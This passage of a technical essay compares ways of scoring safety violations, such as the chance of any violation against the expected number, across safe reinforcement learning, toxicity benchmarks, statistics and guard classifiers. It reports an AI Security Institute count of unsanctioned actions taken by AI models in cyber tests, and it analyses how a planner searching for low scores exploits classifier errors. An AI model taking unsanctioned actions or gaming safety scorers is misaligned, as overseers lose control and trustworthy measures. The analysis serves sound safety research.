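Chen and colleagues say that Theorem 1 can explain these results. But the theorem compares the best possible rewards under two limits, while the experiment compares two learning algorithms that also differ in other ways. Separating the effect of the limits from those other differences would require training the same algorithm under both limits.

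### Humanoid and drone tests

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to any limit that depends on a whole run, including limits on V and on summed cost. Its gradient formula multiplies the log-probability terms by the run's total cost, minus a baseline that may depend on what has happened so far. The baseline can make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. For a limit on V with no baseline, the formula reduces to the one from Chen and colleagues.

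A baseline also lets the learner use runs with violations. Suppose the learner subtracts a baseline of 0.9 from G. A clean run then has a weight of 0.1, and a run with a violation has a weight of −0.9. The negative weight makes the actions in that run less likely.

At each update, their algorithm considers only changes that should keep the controller within the limit, and looks for the one closest to the change that would most improve reward. They prove that if the first controller is safe, later ones are unlikely to exceed the limit by more than a certain margin. The margin depends on systematic errors in the estimates and on the number of runs per update.

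In practice they trained the robots on a cost for each step instead of on V. This cost was close to 1 in unsafe states and slightly higher near the edge of the safe region than far inside it, and the learner limited its discounted sum. A cost that depends only on whether the whole run was clean "tends to stall learning", which they suggest may be because it gives so little feedback.

They prove that a limit on such a sum implies a limit on V. They also state, without proof, that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, and the example of the agent that is unsafe on only 1 per cent of its trips confirms this.

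Discounting weakens the guarantee because it gives late violations little weight. With the discount factor of 0.99, the bound on V becomes δ times the average of 0.99⁻ᵏ over all steps, starting from k = 0. That is about 3 for the humanoid robot (500 steps, δ = 0.1) and about 115 for the drone (1,000 steps, δ = 0.05). Since no probability exceeds 1, these bounds guarantee nothing.

Mestres and colleagues nevertheless measured V as the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, and a small Crazyflie drone to keep at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and the edge of its arena. On all four tasks, their method violated the limits in fewer episodes than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and earned similar rewards. The controllers then ran on the real robots without further training,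 and the drone avoided approaching obstacles.

On the squatting task, they also compared their method with other ways of limiting summed cost. It was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it performed better than CPO and very similarly to PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as their method when the penalty was weighted correctly, but they couldn't tell the right weight in advance.

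These tests show that training on a sum can reduce V, but not whether training on V directly would reduce it further. They also don't confirm the theory. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments used fewer runs per update than their proofs require and larger step sizes than the proofs allow, and that they have no tight bounds on the errors in their estimates. Each update also used only 24 or 32 time steps from each simulated robot, while a full episode could last 500 or 1,000, so an update rarely included a whole episode.

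## Whether a second violation matters, and what counts as one case

The choice between V and the sum depends on how much harm a second violation does. Let wₖ be the harm from the kth violation in a plan and N the number of violations. The plan does that harm only if it contains at least k violations, so

expected harm = w₁ × P(N ≥ 1) + w₂ × P(N ≥ 2) + w₃ × P(N ≥ 3) + …

The first of these probabilities is V, and their sum is the expected number of violations. For Plan B they are 0.83, 0.43 and 0.09, which add up to its summed score of 1.35. V is therefore the right measure if only w₁ is above zero, and the summed score is the right measure if all the weights are equal. The above-cutoff count also treats each additional case as an additional loss, but only if the case scores above the cutoff.

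Real harms often combine a one-off cost with a cost for each violation. If the bank closing the account costs the company £10,000 and putting each violation right costs £1,000, the expected total cost is £9,900 for Plan A, £9,686 for Plan B and £7,958 for Plan C. Plan A would be the cheapest only if the closure cost less than about £250.

### After the first violation

Suppose one of this month's invoices can only be paid in a way that breaks the company's rules. Every plan then has a V of 1, however the planner makes the other twenty payments. A planner that minimises V might therefore check each supplier carefully, or it might break the rules twenty more times.

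*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls an event "terminal" if nothing after it affects how good the outcome is. Minimising V treats every violation as terminal. This is harmless if a violation ends the plan, as a crash that destroys a drone would, because no second violation can happen and V equals the expected number of violations. The two objectives differ only when the plan can continue after a violation, and minimising V can then do damage because it ignores further violations.

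### Long plans

In a long plan, V can be close to 1 before anything has gone wrong. Suppose two plans each have 10,000 independent steps, with a violation risk of 0.001 per step in one and 0.002 in the other. V is 0.99995 for the safer plan and even closer to 1 for the other, but the expected numbers of violations are 10 and 20.

A planner with exact figures would still choose the safer plan, because its V is lower by about 0.000045. But if there is a single £10,000 charge however many violations occur, that difference is worth 45p, and almost any other consideration would outweigh it. If each violation costs £1,000 instead, the plans differ by £10,000. Simulation wouldn't help much either, because in 10,000 runs of each plan there is about a 64 per cent chance that every run contains a violation, which would make the plans look equally bad on V.

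Researchers who test generative models face the same problem. One common measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of K outputs scores above a cutoff, usually 0.5. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, uses this measure and notes that it increases with the number of outputs sampled.

*ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tests models that write captions for images or make images from text. It compares a model that gives K − 1 toxic outputs out of K with a model that gives only one. Both have the same toxicity probability, although the first is worse. The paper therefore adds the absolute toxicity ratio, the share of all outputs that are toxic. With ten outputs per prompt, the ratio is 90 per cent for the first model and 10 per cent for the second. If every prompt has some chance of a toxic output, sampling more outputs per prompt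 pushes toxicity probability towards 1 but leaves the expected ratio unchanged.

The ratio loses information too. Suppose a model produces ten outputs for each of ten prompts, and ten of the hundred outputs are toxic. The ratio is 10 per cent whether all ten come from one prompt or one comes from each prompt, but the toxicity probability is 10 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

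The main measure Wang and colleagues propose averages the ratio over many cutoffs and subtracts the result from the same average for the inputs. As with the above-cutoff count, averaging over all cutoffs gives back the scores themselves, so this measure ranks models with the same inputs almost exactly by average score. They tested nine captioning models on 21,559 toxic images, with ten captions per image. Their measure and toxicity probability ranked the six most toxic models in the same order but the other three in opposite orders. CLIP-ViL produced a toxic caption for 0.74 per cent of images, against 3.41 per cent for OFA, yet OFA did better on the new measure. CLIP-ViL had too few toxic captions to explain this reversal, so scores below the 0.5 cutoff must account for at least part of it.

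### Minimising V first and the expected number second

One fix is to minimise V first and then, among the plans that tie, choose the one with the fewest expected violations. In the month with the unavoidable violation, every plan has a V of 1, so the planner would make the other twenty payments as safely as it could. It would also replan sensibly once it detected an unexpected violation.

Researchers in planning already use two-stage rules, but copying them exactly would not work here. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) covers agents that can get stuck in states from which they can't reach their goal. It proposes choosing the plan most likely to reach the goal and breaking ties by the expected cost of successful runs. If the goal is to finish without a violation, every successful run has zero violations, so the tied plans remain tied.

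*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also includes the cost of failed runs, but only until the goal becomes unreachable. That happens at the first violation, so later ones still don't matter. For the repair to work, the second stage has to count violations through to the end of every run.

Even then, the second stage has no effect unless two plans have exactly the same V. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, under a strict order of priority, even the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second. In terms of the weights above, w₁ is infinitely larger than the rest. For example, the 10,000-step plan at 0.001 per step has a V about five in a million lower than that of a single step with a 0.99996 chance of being a violation. The two-stage rule therefore selects the long plan, even though it has ten expected violations instead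 of about one.

Learned scores make exact ties even less likely, because a classifier seldom gives a score of exactly 1. Suppose the company has already made a payment that scores 0.99. It can finish the month with either one payment that has a 0.5 chance of breaking the rules, or forty payments that have a 0.49 chance of all breaking them and are otherwise all in order. If these risks are independent of the first payment, V is 0.9950 with the single payment and 0.9949 with the forty. The two-stage rule therefore selects the forty payments, which add 19.6 violations on average instead of 0.5, even though their lower V matters only in the 1 per cent chance that the first payment was in order.

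A designer could treat small differences in V as ties and break them by the expected number of violations, but the preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose plans A, B and C have V of 0.100, 0.108 and 0.116, and have 3, 2 and 1 expected violations. If differences of up to 0.01 count as ties, B beats A and C beats B because each has fewer expected violations. But A beats C, because its V is lower by 0.016, which is too much to count as a tie.

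To avoid the circle, the planner could consider only the plans within 0.01 of the lowest V and choose the one with the fewest expected violations, which is the plan with 2. But if the plan with 3 became unavailable, the planner would switch to the plan with 1, even though it had not chosen the plan with 3.

Adding the two costs, as in the bank example, avoids these problems, but someone has to decide how much a first violation counts relative to later ones. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, who study planning problems with dead ends, object that neither strict priority nor a penalty for failure lets an operator directly control the trade-off between safety and efficiency. Their objection is strongest when the penalty is just a number to tune. It is weaker if the bank really will charge £10,000, because the company then already has the number it needs.

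### One breach or sixty

The sum and the count have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how the designer divides a plan into cases. Suppose one way of running a server has a 60 per cent chance of a single breach lasting an hour. Another is certain to cause three separate breaches of a minute each. The designer could score each breach as one case or score every minute separately:

| | One hour-long breach, 60% likely | Three one-minute breaches, certain |
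|---|---|---|
| S, scored per breach | 0.6 | 3 |
| S, scored per minute | 36 | 3 |
| V, either way | 0.6 | 1 |

The sum is lower for the hour-long breach when each breach is a case, and lower for the short breaches when each minute is a case. The count of cases over a cutoff of 0.5 reverses in the same way, because the hour-long breach goes from 1 case to 60 while the short breaches stay at 3. V doesn't change, because dividing the hour differently doesn't affect whether a breach happens.

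The independence formula would still give the wrong V here, because the sixty minutes are linked. The division into cases can also change what counts as a violation. If the rules forbid splitting a large payment to avoid needing approval, each small payment may look fine on its own while the set breaks the rules. V then depends on whether the designer applies the predicate to single payments or to sets.

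How a designer divides the plan into cases should depend on how the harm builds up. If an intruder copies all the records in the first minute, an hour-long breach is hardly worse than a short one, and each breach should be one case. If every extra minute exposes more customers, minutes are the better unit. A designer who weights cases by harm can use either unit, because replacing one case of harm h with sixty cases of harm h/60, all with the same score, leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

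The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide what to count after its cyber tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is an average of 0.16 actions per run, but only 8 per cent of runs had any, and those runs averaged 1.9.

On both measures, the figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about seven times that for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

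But AISI says the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and clustered into a few connected behaviours. Counting all the actions in a run as one case would reduce the total from 19 to 10 and the average per run from 0.16 to 0.08. The share of runs with any action would still be 8 per cent.

### False positives in statistics

Statisticians have long had a version of this disagreement. A researcher who tests several hypotheses at once may get false positives, which are results that appear to show an effect where there is none. *Are Per-Family Type I Error Rates Relevant in Social and Behavioral Science?* (Frane, 2015) compares two ways to measure this risk for a "family" of related tests. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive, which corresponds to V. The per-family error rate is the expected number of false positives, which corresponds to S.

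*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives a familywise rate, the chance of at least one false positive, of 40 per cent for ten independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The per-family rate, the expected number of false positives, is 0.5.

Frane quotes a statistician who in 1966 called the choice between the two rates "essentially a matter of taste". The usual safeguard, the Bonferroni procedure, limits both rates by dividing the acceptable risk equally among the tests, but newer procedures limit only the familywise rate.

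Holm's procedure, for example, starts with the result that has the strongest evidence and applies the Bonferroni standard. If that result passes, the procedure applies a slightly easier standard to the next one, and so on until one fails. If the first result is a false positive, the family already contains an error, so more false positives don't change the familywise rate. If it is a real effect, fewer tests remain that could produce a false positive. The easier standards therefore keep the familywise rate within its limit, but they can raise the expected number of errors.

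Frane measured the difference by simulating two groups of 50 people with no real differences between them. With five outcomes correlated at 0.6, a related procedure by Hommel kept the familywise rate below 0.05, but the per-family rate was about 0.067. As the correlation approaches 1, the per-family rate approaches 0.25, because the false positives increasingly occur together.

Frane recommends the per-family rate when "every mistake hurts". If a study reports that a therapy improves several symptoms, many false findings are worse than one. The familywise rate may be enough when errors after the first do little additional harm. It also suits drug regulators. According to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, their main concern is a false positive on any of a trial's endpoints, the outcomes it was set up to measure.

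Other research can tolerate a few errors. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, a set of statistics notes, describes a brain-scan dataset with about 16,000 tests, one for each small region, and calls one or two false positives "probably fine". Limiting the expected number of false positives to 2 allows a risk of about 0.000125 per test. A Bonferroni limit of 0.05 for the whole family would allow only a fortieth of that, so the researcher would miss more real responses. *On optimal two‐stage testing of multiple mediators* gives a procedure that keeps the expected number at or below a chosen limit, which can be greater than 1, unlike a limit on the probability of any false positive.

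Keselman (2015), in *Per Family or Familywise Type I Error Control*, replies to Frane with a compromise called the k-familywise rate, the probability of at least k false positives. For plans, setting k to 2 means minimising P(N ≥ 2), which is 0 for Plan A, 0.43 for Plan B and 0.21 for Plan C. Plan A is best because it has only one payment. This criterion suits a company whose bank forgives one mistake and closes the account at the second. But as Keselman points out, the number of errors beyond k still makes no difference.

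Keselman also discusses how to define a family. A researcher who divides an experiment into three families and allows each a familywise rate of 0.05 could have an overall rate of up to 0.15. Keselman repeats the advice to choose small, focused families, and to choose them before running the tests to prevent cheating.

V depends on the boundaries of a plan in the same way. Suppose one payment system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that causes a violation every month of the year, and another has an independent 5 per cent chance of a violation each month. If each month is a plan, the second system has the lower V, at 0.05 against 0.20. If the whole year is one plan, the second system's V rises to 0.46 while the first's stays at 0.20, so the first has the lower V.

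## How miscalibrated scores change which plan wins

Most of the comparisons so far treated a score of 0.45 as a 45 per cent chance of a violation. But a trained classifier can rank cases correctly, giving riskier payments higher scores, even when those scores are wrong as probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant case. Squaring every score does not change a classifier's AUROC, but it makes a calibrated classifier miscalibrated.

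### The same order with different probabilities

Suppose Plans A, B and C keep their scores, but the true probability that a payment scored s is a violation could be s itself, its square, its square root or a tenth of it. A higher score means a higher risk in all four cases. If violations are independent, the true figures for Plans A, B and C, in that order, are:

| True probability | Expected violations | V |
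|---|---|---|
| s | 0.90, 1.35, **0.95** | 0.90, 0.83, 0.70 |
| s² | 0.81, 0.61, 0.32 | 0.81, 0.49, 0.31 |
| √s | 0.95, 2.01, 2.74 | 0.949, 0.964, 0.972 |
| s/10 | 0.090, 0.135, 0.095 | 0.090, 0.129, 0.092 |

A planner that adds up the raw scores always chooses Plan A. If the true chance of a violation is s², Plan C has fewer than half as many expected violations, so this is a bad mistake. It is also hard to notice afterwards, because the planner predicted 0.90 violations a month for Plan A and gets 0.81, which looks fairly accurate. Its large error was in the estimate for Plan C, which it never carried out.

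A planner that calculates V from the raw scores always chooses Plan C. That is the right choice if the true probabilities are s², but Plan A is better if they are √s or s/10. In the last row, every score is ten times too high. Scaling every score by the same factor doesn't change which plan has the lowest sum, but it can change which has the lowest V, because V gets closer to the sum as probabilities shrink.

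The summed score therefore ranks plans correctly only if the scores are proportional to the true probabilities. Ranking by V requires the probabilities themselves and the links between violations. Pointwise comparison and the above-cutoff count require only the correct order of the scores, though for the count the cutoff must also be in the right place.

If a designer squares the scores but leaves the cutoff at 0.5, Plan C's largest payment, now at 0.30, falls below the cutoff. Plan C's count drops from 1 to 0, while the other two plans' counts stay at 1 and 0. Whether keeping the cutoff at 0.5 is an error depends on how it was chosen. If someone chose it by looking at which payments deserved attention, it should move to 0.25. If it came from a calculation of costs and means "at least as likely as not", it should stay at 0.5 for the corrected probabilities, and the original count was wrong.

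### Perspective's scores after retraining

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how the retraining affected published results.

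They compared the published scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences split into prompts and continuations, with new scores from February 2023. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The average prompt score had fallen by 34 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of prompts scoring over 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49 per cent decrease, but those two figures give 46 per cent.

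About 10,000 prompts moved below 0.5, while 232 moved above it. If retraining had only rescaled the scores, every prompt that crossed the cutoff would have moved in the same direction, so the order of some prompts must have changed too.

Researchers used these scores to compare language models, each of which writes several continuations for every prompt. Besides toxicity probability, Pozzobon and colleagues use expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. They also use toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that score over 0.5 and is the same quantity as the absolute toxicity ratio.

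HELM, a widely used benchmark, tested 37 models with five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. HELM kept the scores each model received when it was added, so different versions of the Perspective toxicity scorer had scored different models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models and the rank on that measure changed for 24. For expected maximum toxicity, 18 values and 21 ranks changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd on toxic fraction, where first is least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places although its toxic fraction stayed at 0.101.

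These changes show what happens when a comparison mixes scorers, as when a planner scores Plan A with last year's classifier and Plan C with this year's. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a new scorer replaces the old one for every model. Such a replacement can also change ranks, because keeping the cutoff at 0.5 after scores fall is like raising the cutoff on the old scale.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones. This will be impossible with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these can't be used to score a new model's output.

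Hartmann and colleagues also explain why the scores were never probabilities for ordinary text. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a payments classifier is calibrated on an equal mix of violations and proper payments, but only 2 per cent of the company's payments are violations. If each kind of payment otherwise looks the same as in the mix, the odds have to be multiplied by 0.02/0.98:

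p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × 0.02/0.98

A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 0.02, and a score of 0.9 means 0.155. The expected violations become 0.155 for Plan A, 0.049 for Plan B and 0.033 for Plan C. As with the squares, the payments still rank in the same order, but Plan C now has the lowest sum.

### Good rankings with bad labels

Guards, which are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that one guard, Qwen3Guard, is among the best at separating safe from unsafe text, but its probabilities are less reliable and it makes more errors with a confidence above 90 per cent.

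Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested 14 small open models on pairs of photographs that accompany the same request, to measure how much of the error comes from a badly placed cutoff. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. One photograph shows a rail yard from above, and in the other the user is standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5 per cent for the first and 26.9 per cent for the second. The order is right, but both scores are below 50 per cent, so it labelled both scenes safe. A planner minimising the number of cases over the cutoff would be indifferent between the two, whereas one comparing the scores would choose the rail yard from above.

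Over 600 such pairs, the model scored the unsafe scene higher in 88.0 per cent and labelled both scenes correctly in 40.0 per cent. That difference overstates the problem, because getting two labels right is harder than putting two scenes in order. Even random scores would order 50 per cent of pairs correctly and, with the cutoff at their median, label both scenes correctly in 25 per cent. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the 88.0 per cent with the share of single scenes labelled correctly, which was 69.8 per cent. They divide the gap of 18.2 points into three parts:

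- About 9 points come from the cutoff. The best single cutoff would raise accuracy from 69.8 to 79.0 per cent.
- About 7 points are due to overlap. Some safe scenes score higher than some unsafe ones, so no single cutoff can separate them.
- About 2 points come from order that holds only within a pair. An unsafe scene may score higher than its safe partner but lower than safe scenes from other situations.

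The figure of 79.0 per cent is a best case, because the cutoff was chosen using the labels of the same scenes it was tested on. When Barrios and Barrios chose the cutoff on half the data and tested it on the other half, it closed between 32 and 45 per cent of the gap for the two models that ranked scenes best.

They also tried setting the cutoff at the batch's average score, which needs no labels. Accuracy for Qwen3.5-2B rose to 76.9 per cent. But half of these scenes were unsafe, which suits a cutoff in the middle of the scores. When one scene in ten was unsafe, the method typically recovered 31 per cent of the cutoff loss, down from 66 per cent. It would be a poor choice for payments of which 2 per cent are violations.

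The benchmark's unsafe photographs tend to be larger, and a rule that looks only at image size gets 82.3 per cent of the labels right. Because this flaw could have made the rankings look better than they are, Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size. The AUROC of the two best-ranking models fell by 0.013 or less, so these models weren't relying on size.

Language models that act as judges can distort the distances between scores. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied code reconstructed from machine instructions, before and after a language model made it more readable. A judge model and one person rated the usefulness of both versions of 20 functions on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the person's average rose by 1.25, from 3.00 to 4.25, while the judge's rose by 3.45, from 1.30 to 4.75.

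If the person is right, a planner that used the judge's ratings to decide whether the rewriting was worthwhile would value it 2.8 times too highly. The person may be wrong, because they had no experience of this kind of work, and when they rated four pairs a second time, only a quarter of the ratings were identical. Either way, the correlation of 0.77 does not reflect the disagreement about size.

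*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious distortion when models judge how severe other models' safety failures are. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44 per cent of the failures that GPT-5 had called critical or high as low or as no failure at all. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did this about 10 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did it 4 per cent of the time when it judged again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, a stronger model, and not with a panel of people. Gautam and colleagues argue that rank correlation is the wrong test for a judge, because a judge can rank the models correctly while underrating their worst failures.

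If a judge misses the same share of severe failures in every plan, the count still ranks plans correctly on average. For example, if one plan has ten severe failures and another has eight, and the judge misses 44 per cent of them in both, the average counts are 5.6 and 4.5. The ranking can go wrong when the judge misses a larger share in one plan than in the other. If it misses 44 per cent of the first plan's failures and 10 per cent of the second's, the average counts are 5.6 and 7.2, and the planner chooses the first plan even though it has more severe failures.

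### Calibrated on average but not for a plan

Calibration applies to all the cases that receive a given score as a group, but a plan contains only some of those cases, and they may not be typical.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.2 to a thousand payments. Half go to suppliers the company has used for years, and 5 per cent of those are violations. The other half go to new suppliers, and 35 per cent of those are violations. Overall, 20 per cent are violations, so the score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. Now compare a plan with ten payments to new suppliers and a plan with twelve payments to old ones, all scored 0.2:

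| | Ten new suppliers | Twelve old suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Expected violations | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| V from the scores | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| True V | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The planner chooses the new suppliers under either objective, although that plan has almost six times as many expected violations. Counting cases over a cutoff doesn't change the choice, because all 22 payments are on the same side of any cutoff. The errors would tend to cancel out if the company mostly paid a random mixture of suppliers, but plans usually differ systematically, such as by relying on one kind of supplier. A planner that searches for low scores will also tend to find the kinds of case that the classifier underestimates.

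*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares human and model scores for the same customer-service conversations. On safety in irreversible actions, the human scores were 4.0 to 6.1 times the judge models' scores for telecom conversations, but only 1.2 to 1.8 times for retail. Multiplying all the judges' scores by 3 would leave the telecom scores too low and make the retail scores too high. The ratios use one annotator's scores, but two other annotators also gave telecom conversations high safety scores.

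Barrios and Barrios found that correcting scores separately for each situation can help. One of their benchmarks, VSCBench, has three safe and three unsafe images for each question. They subtracted the average score of each question's six images from each image's score, which raised the AUROC, averaged over the 14 models, from 0.749 to 0.834. When they first shuffled the images between questions, the same subtraction gave an AUROC of only 0.765. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing an error specific to each question.

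A payments planner could do the equivalent by comparing each payment with others to the same supplier, but this only makes sense if every supplier has a similar mixture of good and bad payments. Half of a supplier's payments could score above its average even if all of them are in order. If a supplier's payments are all violations, subtracting the average hides that the supplier is the problem.

### What recalibration can repair

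Recalibration uses labelled cases to fit a curve from old scores to new ones. The simplest method, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, T. It converts a score to log-odds, divides by T and converts back:

new score = 1/(1 + e^(−L/T)), where L = ln(s/(1 − s))

In temperature scaling, a T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) explains. The paper found in tests that guards tend to be overconfident and that temperature scaling reduces the error. A score of 0.5 never moves, so the method leaves the predicted class unchanged, as *UniGuard* (2026) notes. Temperature scaling can therefore change the sum and V, but it can't fix a misplaced cutoff at 0.5. Platt scaling can fix one because it also shifts the log-odds. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never slopes downwards, so with enough labels it could recover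 the relationship p = s².

All three methods take only the score as input. They cannot distinguish the new suppliers from the old ones in the example above, because all the payments share one score before recalibration and will still share one score after it. A designer would have to fit separate curves for new and old suppliers or retrain the classifier on data that includes whether a supplier is new.

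The same limit applies to classifiers that give almost everything an extreme score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that labels immediately with one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning guard gave a score of zero or one 99.8 per cent of the time. Recalibration could replace the zeros with a more realistic number, but a harmless step and a slightly risky one that both scored zero would still get the same number.

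The labelled cases also have to resemble the new ones. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard's decision was correct, testing on each of 13 datasets after training on the others. They report that the estimates could still be useful for ranking decisions on an unfamiliar dataset even when their calibration got worse. They name calibration that carries over to new data as one of the main unsolved problems.

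### Scores near zero

Long plans depend on the part of the scale where recalibration is least reliable. Take the earlier choice between 1,000 steps scored 0.002 each and a single step scored 0.9. Three values of T give:

| T | New score of each small step | Expected violations, 1,000 steps | Expected violations, single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0004 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
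| 1.5 | 0.0156 | 15.6 | 0.81 |

The single step's total hardly changes, while the long plan's total varies by a factor of 37. The planner chooses the long plan when T is 0.8 and the single step at the other two values. Yet T is usually fitted to cases from the whole range of scores, so a few confident mistakes elsewhere in the range could determine the scores near zero.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, wouldn't reveal the problem. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The guard that labels immediately had an error of 4.3 per cent, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5 per cent, which is a good result for deciding whether to block a message. But if the true rate for steps scored 0.002 is 0.0001, the gap is only 0.19 percentage points, far below 1.5, while the summed score for 1,000 steps is 2.0 instead of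 0.1.

Labelling more cases near zero would help, but it takes many labels when violations are rare. For a group of cases with a violation rate p, the typical relative error of an estimate from n labels is √((1 − p)/(np)). To get this error down to 10%, a designer needs 100 labels if p is 0.5 and about 50,000 if p is 0.002.

A smaller sample can be enough when the true rate is far from the break-even point of 0.0009 per step, as with the earlier clean sample of about 3,300. If that sample contained three violations instead, the estimated rate would be almost exactly 0.0009, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.0002 to 0.0027. The long plan could then have between 0.2 and 2.7 expected violations, compared with 0.9 for the single step, and the labels would not be enough to choose between the plans.

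## What happens when a planner searches for low scores

Suppose a planner compares 100 ways of making the same doubtful payment. Each has a true risk of 0.3, and each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Most scores lie between 0.2 and 0.4, but the lowest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero. The planner will therefore choose a version that scores about 0.05, and the company will still face a risk of 0.3.

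*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because the option with the highest estimate tends to have an error in its favour. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. For three payments that each have a true risk of 0.3, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score would average about 0.215.

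The effect is smaller when the options' true risks differ. If the true risks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the planner picks the safest payment 73 per cent of the time, and the score of its choice is too low by 0.054 on average. Both figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. They had originally reported the second figure as 0.022 because of a mistake in a simulation.

### Why calibration doesn't prevent this

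As with the old and new suppliers, a calibrated score can be wrong for the particular payments in a plan, and a search makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 ordinary payments score 0.05. Of these, 9,800 have a true risk of 0.045, and the other 200 are doubtful payments with a true risk of 0.3 that the classifier scored too low. The average risk is 0.05, so the classifier is calibrated. But if a planner tries 100 versions of one doubtful payment, any version that scores 0.05 is of the second kind and has a true risk of 0.3.

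Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the true risks of the 100 versions vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of the true risks is then a fifth of the variance of the scores (0.05² out of 0.05² + 0.1²), so

adjusted score = 0.3 + 0.2 × (score − 0.3)

The lowest score now averages 0.02, and the adjustment raises it to 0.24, which is correct on average. The planner still chooses the same version because the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order. The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a version that scores 0.10 with an error of 0.1 adjusts to 0.26, so the planner would instead choose one that scores 0.15 with an error of 0.02, which adjusts to 0.17.

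*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a method of this kind in simulations and at Meta, and reports that it removed more bias than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A designer would still have to label some of the plans the search produces, because no one can tell from ordinary payments how risky those plans are.

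### Where each objective sends the search

Minimising the total score favours plans with cases that the classifier scores too low. For example, if a plan has ten payments, each with a true risk of 0.3, the true total is 3. If the planner compares 100 complete plans whose errors are independent, the lowest total score averages 2.2. If it can instead choose among ten versions of each payment separately, the lowest total score averages 1.5, because it can pick a favourable error for each payment. Since each payment adds to the total separately, the planner needs only 100 scores to find the lowest total among ten billion combinations, which makes planning easier but also makes the classifier's errors easier to exploit.

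The count turns a small error into a large one. A payment with a true risk of 0.6 and the same error falls below a cutoff of 0.5 about 16 per cent of the time. With 20 independent versions of the payment, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one falls below the cutoff. With ten such payments, the planner has a 73 per cent chance of finding a plan with a count of zero, even though the expected number of violations is six. Minimising the sum over the same versions would give a total of about 4.1, which is also too low but still looks dangerous.

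A payment with a true risk of 0.9 would need an error of four standard deviations to score below the cutoff, and the chance of finding one among 20 versions is less than 0.1 per cent. Lowering that payment's risk to 0.8 does not improve the planner's objective, and neither does improving a payment that is already below the cutoff, so the planner concentrates on payments just above it.

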